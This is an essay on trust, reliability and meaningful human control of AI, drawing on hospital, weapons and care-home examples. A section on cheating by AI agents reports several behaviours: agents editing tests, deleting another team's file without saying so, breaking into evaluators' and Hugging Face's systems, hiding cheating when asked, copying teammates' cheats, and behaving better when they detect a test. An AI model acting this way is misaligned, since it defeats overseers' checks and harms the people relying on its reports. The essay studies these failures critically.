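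Stand-ins like this have affected real patients. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking the cost forecasts against the bills could not have revealed this.

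### Cheating by AI agents

AI agents also pursue stand-ins. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent might alter the test that its program fails instead of repairing the program, and its task score would be the same either way. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in coding tasks and uses software to detect whether an agent takes them. The shortcuts create cases where the purpose and the stand-in differ, as with the patient about to leave the island.

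Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

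The tracker shows large differences that a user could not infer from task scores, but a cheating rate is also a record of behaviour. A model that rarely cheats in these scenarios may have learned to do what users want, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of shortcut testers look for. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers don't end up training models on them, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

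Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a more revealing case. In its cybersecurity tests, models have to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system while obeying certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that staff had set up wrongly, so that a model could only fail or cheat. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

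Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. AISI suggests that the details of training matter more than capability alone. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they didn't always admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

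People may also learn little from an agent's record about how it will behave alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When they saw a cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still did. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

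Tests are even less informative if the system can recognise them. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing the laboratory test however often it was repeated, but researchers had already found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Studies of language models have found that some can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they classify a situation as a test. This can happen even if their developers, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, did not intend it.

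Agents also cheat outside such measurements. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Such lists include only what somebody noticed, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

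The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states a natural inference about settings where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions a study that lends it some support, published by Anthropic in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Good behaviour on small tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour on important ones. This is a problem for Roff and Danks's idea of training a weapon with its unit on low-stakes missions, because soldiers might come to trust it based on situations where a shortcut offered little gain.

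### What a published specification can tell a user

Some developers publish a description of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version of the Spec names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

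Users can learn things from such a document that they could hardly learn by watching a model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's chain of command, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A doctor who uses a discharge assistant built on such a model can therefore see that its developer may restrict what she can ask of it. The Spec also helps users identify faults. If an agent deletes files that another team needs, its user can point out that OpenAI wants models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Without a published standard, a company could more easily claim that its product was working as intended.

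In Lee and See's terms, the Spec gives people information about purpose. They can't learn from it whether training has given the model that purpose or a stand-in for it, and the two discharge systems on the island could have come with identical specifications. OpenAI acknowledges a gap of this kind. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles.

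In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers that several considerations all support, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The examples have the same weakness as the island's patients. If honesty and kindness both support the same reply, the example doesn't show which should come first when they conflict, so it doesn't help a user who wants to know what the model prioritises.

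### Whether a machine has values to understand

Roff and Danks partly agree with the objection that it is a mistake to look for values in software. They warn in their slides that human ideas of reasons, beliefs and desires need not apply to autonomous weapons, especially ones that learn. If those ideas don't apply, soldiers who try to understand a weapon as they would a comrade may misunderstand it.

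But their argument doesn't require the machine to have an inner life. Saying that system B values low readmissions above health can simply mean that it will send a sicker patient home if he is likely to go elsewhere for treatment. People can discover this by changing one detail of a case at a time and seeing when the advice changes. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a similar idea for a convoy in which some lorries drive themselves and soldiers drive the rest. Soldiers should be able to ask what the system would do if it met an obstacle, and get an explanation in their own language. Such answers are useful only if they match what the system would do, and AISI's experience with self-reports gives some reason to doubt that they will.

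A more serious worry is that a system may have no steady priorities. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This makes it hard to tell whether such an agent values honest work. People also behave worse in bad company, but a sergeant has a lifetime's experience of people and some idea which of her soldiers will join in. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents. Someone could still learn which circumstances change an agent's behaviour, and would then understand the agent rather well. If nobody can, that is a good reason to keep the agent away from work where its priorities matter.

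### Trust, reliance and goodwill

Many philosophers would object that Roff and Danks are not describing trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which is why broken trust feels like betrayal. Her example is Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Russell Hardin argued instead that I trust you because it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, often because you want our relationship to continue.

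Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that doctors and patients can rely on an AI system, but that it can't be trustworthy because it has no motives towards them. Hatherley worries that if such systems take over the authority of doctors, patients will have nobody to trust, even if they can rely on the systems.

*Keep Trusting* and *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* both describe the resulting dilemma. If trust requires goodwill or full agency, talk of trustworthy AI makes no sense. If it doesn't, trustworthiness seems to be just another word for reliability. Military writers often accept the second option. Konaev and colleagues, for example, define trust as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. RUSI, the British defence think tank, tries to avoid the dilemma by defining trust in AI without reference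 to intentions or morality, but still holds that trust depends on more than performance. In its view, commanders must also trust the purpose for which people use the system, and military organisation and leadership will have to change.

Baier and Hatherley are probably right about the word "trust". "Thick reliance" might have been a better name for what Roff and Danks want, and using it would lose nothing that matters for control. A hospital manager choosing between systems A and B needs to know what each will do when a patient is leaving the area, and it makes no difference whether either system has any goodwill toward the patient. The goodwill of the people behind the system still matters, because B's makers betrayed someone if they knew that it followed readmissions and told the hospital otherwise.

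### Whether trust takes the place of control

Even thick trust in a system doesn't give people control over it, just as a prisoner may understand a guard's motives perfectly and still be unable to leave the cell. McFarland points out in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that engineers usually discuss military AI in terms of trust, which involves accepting some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers and diplomats discuss it in terms of control, which involves trying to reduce that uncertainty.

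In research on organisations, McFarland finds two views of how trust and control are related. One is that they are substitutes, so an employer who trusts her staff more supervises them less, and the other is that they are complements that can reinforce each other. If they are substitutes, making AI more trustworthy would tend to weaken control, as happened with the busy manager who stopped studying her staffing plans because they were nearly always good. McFarland proposes that the law should limit what a system may do and leave room for trust within those limits. Designers would have to make sure operators never need to trust a system beyond them.

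This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide where the limits go, and that requires some knowledge of the system's dispositions. If the health service knows that B follows readmissions, it can confine B to the island, where this does no harm. B's record alone would give it no reason to choose that limit. Danks makes a related point about weapons that nobody can recall after launch. The human decision that matters is whether to start the mission, and the person who makes it has to consider both the system and its surroundings beforehand. Understanding why the system acts as it does therefore makes the decision to launch more meaningful, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse.

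### Whether this is only deeper predictability

Someone who thinks good performance is enough can accept nearly everything so far. If knowing why a system acts as it does helps people foresee what it will do in unfamiliar cases, that knowledge seems to be a better way of making the system predictable.

Defining unpredictability as the average squared error of the best available forecast supports this. Suppose B advised keeping 95% of patients with infected wounds in hospital on the island, but in the city it advises this for only 10% of those who would go elsewhere if they got worse. An observer who knows only the island record will forecast 0.95 for these city patients and have an average error of 0.1 × 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.95², or about 0.81. An observer who knows B's goal might forecast 0.1, for an average error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Knowing why B gives its advice therefore makes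 it much more predictable in the ordinary sense of the word.

So the objection is largely right. If two systems would act the same way in every possible case, it is hard to see why a hospital should care which one it uses. People might still care if a judge reached the right verdicts out of spite, but the discharge systems feel no spite. However, the observer who did better in the city could not have learned what they needed from the island's results.

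But this deeper predictability doesn't make a system's aims right. A manager who has read B's design documents could predict most of its mistakes in the city and explain each of them. To protect the man with the infected wound, she would also need the power to overrule B, or a different system whose advice depended on the state of his wound.

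## Responding to human reasons and tracing outcomes to people

If a discharge system's advice depended on the man's wound, the system would respond to his doctors' reason for keeping him in hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this responsiveness one of two conditions for meaningful human control. The other is that someone understands both the system and their own responsibility for what it does. They take both conditions from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

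### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out that theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They are compatibilists, so they think people can be morally responsible even if everything they do has causes that go back to before they were born. They are among the compatibilists who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, deny that responsibility depends on the freedom to do otherwise. Suppose a learner driver in a car with dual controls turns right because she wants to. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have turned the car right. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guided it to the right and is responsible for the turn.

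Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control*. A person has it when the process that leads to their action is their own and responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, the process must lead the person to recognise relevant reasons in many situations and to act on them in at least some. A woman with a severe fear of open spaces might recognise that she ought to help a neighbour who has collapsed in the street, yet be unable to leave the house.

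A person's decision-making process can respond to reasons without being their own, for example if they have been brainwashed. To make the process their own, they have to take responsibility for it. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew they were relying on a random method.

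Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits machines better than some of its rivals because it bases responsibility on the kind of process that leads to an action. Some philosophers hold instead that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape the influence of causes, and on that view handing a decision to a machine might end anyone's responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to AI. They treat an AI system, along with the people and rules around it, as part of the process through which people act.

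### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, a term from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Rafael Nadal and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees him win, and takes it for the live match. Later the match resumes and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion was justified and turned out to be true, but the viewer didn't know it, because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

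Nozick therefore required a belief to follow the truth. If the thing weren't true, the person wouldn't believe it, and if it were true, they would. The corresponding conditions for a system and a reason are:

- if the reason were present, the system would act on it;
- if the reason were absent, the system would not act as if it were present.

Both conditions are necessary. For example, the presence of children near a target is a reason to hold fire. A weapon that always fires fails the first condition. A broken weapon that never fires meets the first, since it holds fire whenever children are near, but fails the second because it also holds fire when they aren't.

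Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to track both facts about the world and the moral reasons of the people who use them. A weapon, for example, should behave differently if children arrive or if its commander has agreed to a ceasefire. A system can appear to do well while failing to track the relevant facts. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so it would have misclassified a husky in snow.

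A system that works with probabilities can meet their standard, and people have to decide how often it must respond correctly for a given purpose. But it must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. A health service with only the island's records couldn't show that system A tracked patients' health, even though it did, because system B had the same record.

### How tracking differs from reliability

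Suppose four care homes use robots to bring residents their pills. In each home, a doctor takes one resident off her heart drug because it has begun to harm her.

| Robot | What it does | What happens to the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and tracking | Follows the doctors' current prescriptions and gets 999 deliveries in 1,000 right | The drug stops on Wednesday |
| Reliable but not tracking | Follows a schedule that staff load every Monday and gets 999 deliveries in 1,000 right | She keeps getting the drug until Monday |
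| Tracking but unreliable | Follows current prescriptions, but jams on one round in ten and calls a nurse | The drug stops on Wednesday, but her other tablets sometimes arrive late |
| Neither | Follows Monday's schedule and jams on one round in ten | She keeps getting the drug, sometimes late |

The second robot's failure rate doesn't include the harm to the resident, because its specification requires it to bring her the drug. The third robot fails a hundred times as often as the first, but it never gives anyone a drug that the doctor has stopped. Which of the two a home should prefer depends on how often prescriptions change and how quickly a nurse can come. If nearly all residents take the same tablets for years and a late dose is dangerous, the reliable robot may well be safer. Tracking is a different property from reliability, and more of it isn't always better for the patient.

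### Tracing

The tracing condition is adapted from the ownership part of guidance control. It requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system be able to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects because of their role.

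The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, and no one intends misuse, but the weapon is not under meaningful human control because no one person meets both requirements.

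The person responsible for an outcome need not be the one at the controls. Many aircraft have a system that steers them away from other planes in an emergency, and pilots normally defer to it, though they can override it. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots should check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else check. Pilots who could have checked and didn't may be responsible if they later cannot avoid a collision. But pilots also rely on mechanics, inspectors and engineers, and any of these people who failed to do their part may be responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check unreasonably hard.

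Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame. Giving someone the title of "responsible officer" therefore isn't enough. In 2018 they doubted that commanders could meet the tracing condition for autonomous weapons. A commander would have to know, among other things, whether the weapon could obey the law in the particular place it was used, whether anyone could switch it off quickly, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

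It is less clear how deep this understanding must go. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether someone needs to know only how a system typically behaves or must be an expert in its inner workings. Kozlovski suggests that the account is deliberately vague on this point so that it can fit different uses. The vagueness is a problem because a manufacturer could claim that a customer who never read the manual was "in a position to understand" the product.

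A system can satisfy both conditions and still do something terrible. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what the commander has reason to want and the commander is plainly to blame. They consider such control necessary for an acceptable system but don't claim that it is sufficient.

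### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for the same action. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that steers right. Its driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and all of these reasons explain the turn. They arrange such reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close in time to the action, like the intention to turn. *Distal* reasons are broader and usually more remote, and include plans, values and social norms.

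A system can respond well to proximal reasons but badly to distal ones. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues describe a car that slows, merges and gives way whenever it should but doesn't respond to its driver's plan to arrive home "safely rather than quickly". The car might take an icy mountain road at the speed limit to save five minutes and still brake perfectly at every bend, so a tester who scored each use of the brakes would find nothing wrong.

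Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to the fatal crash of 2016. The driver wanted both to let the car drive and to get there alive. When those wishes conflicted, the car could not detect it. If it had slowed down and stopped after he failed to respond to its warnings, it would have served the more important wish. More automation might therefore have given him more control, even though he would have been doing less.

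They also suggest that a car might follow a simple rule and act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving herself through thick fog. Her car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. In another, a car stops at the scene of an accident and makes its reluctant driver get out and help.

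They offer this rule only as an illustration, and it has an obvious weakness, because how distal a reason is doesn't determine how much it matters. For example, a driver's plan to win a promotion is more distal than her intention to brake for a dog. If braking would make her late for the interview, then under the rule the car should not brake, unless someone has listed a still more distal norm against killing dogs.

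The distinction is especially useful for AI agents that take many small actions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a scheduling conflict or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them, even though the professor cares a great deal about supervising students. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom has a good reason to see it, and soon the confidential paper is circulating widely. Someone who checked the agent's actions one at a time could approve all of them, because the failure is visible only in the pattern, and only to someone who knows what the professor cares about.

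### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so they can belong to a driver, a designer or a legislature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a driverless car should follow the traffic laws and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric reading of them. They accept that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system is under control.

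Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. It can mean *motivating* reasons, which people act on, or *normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists largely of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons, so engineers who follow it might build systems that carry out people's mistakes.

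Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control also concerns them. A drug addict has motivating reasons, including an overwhelming desire for the drug and a belief about where to get it, but lacks control because the good reasons to stop have no effect. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, people would be in control of themselves even when addicted or hypnotised.

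The argument is convincing about addicts, but applying it to machines creates a problem, because a system that responds only to good reasons may refuse to do what its user asks. Kozlovski imagines a gambler who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to bet his child's college fund. He has very good reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Refusing does seem right when a user wants the car to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge.

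Kozlovski considers a proposal by Luciano Siebert and colleagues that might separate the two cases. Designers would draw moral boundaries around a system's job, so that a car must stay off lawns except in an emergency and must not evaluate its passengers' choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that the gambler's right to choose his own destination is itself a normative reason for the car to obey him. This reply seems better because it explains why designers should put the boundary there. It also means that a system that tracks normative reasons must often respond to people's decisions, even bad ones.

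Veluwenkamp's other worry is about responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that knowing whose reasons a system tracks helps show who controls it. But some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, so a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On the classical utilitarian view, for example, I have a moral reason to visit my mother only because the visit would produce happiness. If visiting your mother would produce as much, I have just as strong a reason to do that. On such a theory, a car's designer and its passenger have the same normative reasons, so learning which reasons the car tracks doesn't show whom to hold responsible.

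He sees three options for defenders of the account. They could reject these moral theories, which many people would find hard to accept. They could go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of the theory of guidance control. Or they could accept that tracking doesn't determine who is responsible and use tracing for that instead, which is the option he prefers.

Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. The professor should make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and a stranger has no such duty. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on reasons that are specifically the professor's. They admit that this works only when someone has a suitable role.

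Veluwenkamp's preferred option requires little change to the account, since tracing was always meant to identify a responsible person. Roles are more useful for answering a practical question he leaves open, which is how designers can find out what a system should respond to. A hospital can learn a lot about this by asking what its nurses, surgeons and managers owe to patients.

### When reasons don't settle the choice

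Kozlovski argues that the relevant reasons often don't point to one answer, which makes tracking harder to understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Possibly neither is the better choice, even though the two aren't equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

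Kozlovski uses the term *reasons underdetermination* for cases where normative reasons don't settle what to do, and more information wouldn't change that. For example, when soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, their commander has to weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could give each of these a weight and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski thinks the result would be absurd because they can't be measured in a common unit. Limiting a system to normative reasons therefore doesn't solve the problem, and setting moral limits on its task doesn't settle the choices within those limits.

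This makes tracing harder too. Suppose a system recommends giving a kidney to patient A, and the doctor asks why A and not B. If the answer is that A is younger, the doctor has a reason to favour A, but B may have been waiting longer. She can't justify the decision to B's family without knowing how the system weighed age against waiting time. If both choices were reasonable, she may also see no grounds for objecting, and so approve a choice that reflects nobody's values in particular.

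Philosophers have proposed different ways to choose in such cases. Those who attribute these cases to the vagueness of words like "better" would pick one precise meaning and apply it. Ruth Chang thinks that people can give themselves a new reason for an option by committing to it, as when someone decides to be a musician. Others suggest that AI systems should make no recommendation, but that would make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

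Even when human reasons don't settle a choice, a system that tracks them can narrow the options, for example by ruling out a patient whose body would reject the kidney. Among the options that remain, it has no further reasons to track until someone chooses. If nobody does, whatever pattern the system follows becomes the policy. Suppose a transplant service chooses between two patients 1,000 times a year, and in 200 of those cases the reasons leave both choices open. If a system always picks the younger patient in those 200, reviewers can't identify a mistake in any one case, but older patients lose all 200 under a rule that no one adopted.

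The people with authority over transplants should therefore make the choice, though they needn't do it case by case. They could set a rule, such as favouring whoever has waited longest or holding a lottery. The system can then track their choice, which means its behaviour should change if they change the rule. Chang's idea of personal commitment fits less well here. A musician may commit her life to the clarinet, but a patient could reasonably object if the kidney went to someone else because of the surgeon's personal commitments.

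### Wood's thermostat

Wood (2026) objects that people have meaningful control over many things that don't track moral reasons. In one example, Wood sets an office thermostat to 72°F, and it keeps the room at that temperature. If a colleague with a medical condition is coming and the cold could make him ill, that is a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat can't detect it.

To show that the example doesn't depend on the device being simple, Wood imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep the room feeling like 72°F to its owner. On the day of the visit, the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat makes the room colder. Wood says the thermostat is under meaningful human control even if the owner can change the settings only early in the morning, and that the owner has simply forgotten about the colleague.

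Wood likewise argues that the law of war requires people, but not their weapons, to weigh moral reasons. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has no meaningful control over where the bullets land, but in Wood's view they still control the gun and use that control very badly. If control of a gun depended on control over where its bullets land, every gust of wind would reduce a soldier's control of the gun.

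The account has a good reply to the simple thermostat example, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and equipment. If the owner learns about the colleague's condition, he turns the dial and the room gets warmer, so the arrangement tracks the reason even though the device understands nothing.

In the smart version, suppose the colleague phones at noon to say that he is coming, and the owner can't change the settings until tomorrow. For the rest of the day the temperature won't respond to the colleague's health, whatever the owner thinks or wants, so it seems that nobody controls it in this respect. The owner may still be to blame if he should have thought of the visit that morning, just as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash he could no longer prevent. A person can remain responsible after losing control, and tracing explains this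 without relying on tracking.

The case of the gun depends on what people want control over. Control over the trigger does little for the people below, who care where the bullets land. This fits the Red Cross's view that users must control a weapon's effects. Wind does reduce an archer's control over where the arrow goes, but this matters only when the wind is strong enough to make the shot too dangerous, which is why tracking needs a threshold.

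Wood is right, however, that when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that autonomous weapons can't track the reasoning that international law requires, they seem to expect the weapon to do the reasoning. Other parts of their paper don't support this expectation. They say that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane without cyclists. Similarly, Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer but that a commander could use where there are no bulldozers. Such limits on where a system is used, which Wood favours, are more a way of satisfying the tracking condition than an alternative to it.

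### Whether tracking is only better reliability

The two care-home robots differ mainly in their specifications, with one following current prescriptions and the other following Monday's schedule. Someone who thinks good performance is enough could therefore argue that tracking is just reliability measured against a better specification. If engineers list the reasons that matter and test whether the system responds to them, tracking seems to add nothing more.

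Engineers can set reliability requirements for rare cases as well as for averages, so the most obvious reply to this objection, that tracking concerns rare cases and reliability concerns averages, fails. They can specify, for example, that a weapon must hold fire in at least 99% of cases where children are near, and test those cases separately. By the rule of three, 300 such tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the weapon meets the requirement.

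The objection is weaker when the list of reasons is open-ended. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the professor's assistant may normally decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. The permission to decline might return if the collaborator is writing about a lawsuit against the professor's university. Some philosophers, notably Jonathan Dancy, think all moral reasons work like this, so a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. Baum and colleagues conclude that a complete code is impossible if this is true.

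Even a complete list of considerations might not help testers much. If 50 considerations can each be present or absent, they can combine in more than a quadrillion ways, and if any of them can change the force of the others, testing each one separately isn't enough. This limits the evidence testers can gather, but it doesn't show that a specification is impossible. Baum and colleagues treat Dancy's view as a working assumption, and say they would give it up for a given kind of work if experience with many agents led to a stable set of principles.

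The objector can also avoid lists. A specification might be "do what the relevant human reasons support", and a system might learn to meet it from examples, as people do. Reliability by that standard is the same as tracking those reasons. But a tester could then count the system's failures only by asking people what the reasons support in each case, and reliability was supposed to be something engineers could measure once they had the specification, whoever supervised the system. This version of the objection succeeds only by putting people's judgement into the specification.

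A similar difficulty arises when people's reasons change. If parliament abolishes an offence, engineers can keep a court's system up to date by linking it to the statute book. But if a hospital gradually starts to worry about tired night nurses, no register records the change, so its staffing system can keep scoring 99% against an outdated specification. Defining the specification as "whatever the hospital now cares about" would solve this only if the hospital had some way to enter its current concerns into the system.

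It also matters whether people's reasons shape the system's output or the output shapes their reasons. Suppose a system's advice always agrees with what the doctors want because it persuades them to change their minds whenever they disagree. Its advice would have been the same if they had started out wanting something else. Brainwashing fails Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition for much the same reason. A record of agreement can't distinguish this system from one whose advice depends on the doctors' reasons.

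The objection therefore holds for lifts, and probably for an air-defence battery that fires only at unmanned missiles, because people can write down in advance nearly everything that matters in these cases. It does not hold for hospital discharges or detention before trial, unless the specification keeps referring back to people. It also doesn't address whether outcomes can be traced to people. A robot that dispenses tablets in a care home could respond to every reason its residents and doctors have, while the home's manager and the robot's supplier each believe the other is responsible for it.

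## What the supervising person must know and be able to do

Suppose the care home's manager and the robot's supplier settle their disagreement by appointing a nurse to oversee the robot. She watches it dispense tablets and signs a form at the end of each round. Her job is now to prevent mistakes, but whether she can do it depends on what she knows about the residents' prescriptions, what happens when she presses the stop button, and how alert she is at four in the morning. It also depends on the robot's reliability, because people often oversee more reliable machines less well.

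### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The nurse lacks it if she sees the robot offering a resident the wrong tablets but the stop button doesn't work. An overseer also lacks it if the organisation always ignores their objections.

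*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what is going wrong and which action would help. Suppose the button works and the nurse is alert, but nobody has told her that a doctor stopped one resident's heart drug that morning. She watches the robot give the resident the drug and sees nothing wrong.

*Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A nurse at the end of a double shift may know about the heart drug and have a working button, yet doze off before the robot reaches the resident. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. An overseer can therefore lack self-control because of how an employer designed the job.

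*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His understanding of the system, power over it and self-control make him more dangerous. Intentions can also conflict without malice. A manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the shortlist may neglect one task for the other.

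Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This seems to conflict with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has meaningful control over it. The commander would meet every condition except fitting intentions, so the commander's oversight would not be effective, and Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. But the two views are compatible if oversight is a job and control is a power, because the commander then has the power but does the job very badly.

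Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not settle how much of each is enough. Someone who meets all four can still make mistakes, as when a nurse misreads a label.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues match these five abilities to their own conditions roughly as follows.

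| What overseers must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
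| Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt | Causal power and self-control |

The article contains little that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law concerns what people do more than what they want, although the Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues point out that the article mentions a system's output but not its input. The nurse's problem with the heart drug lies in the input. She can interpret the robot's output, a tablet in a cup, but she needs to know that the robot is working from an old prescription.

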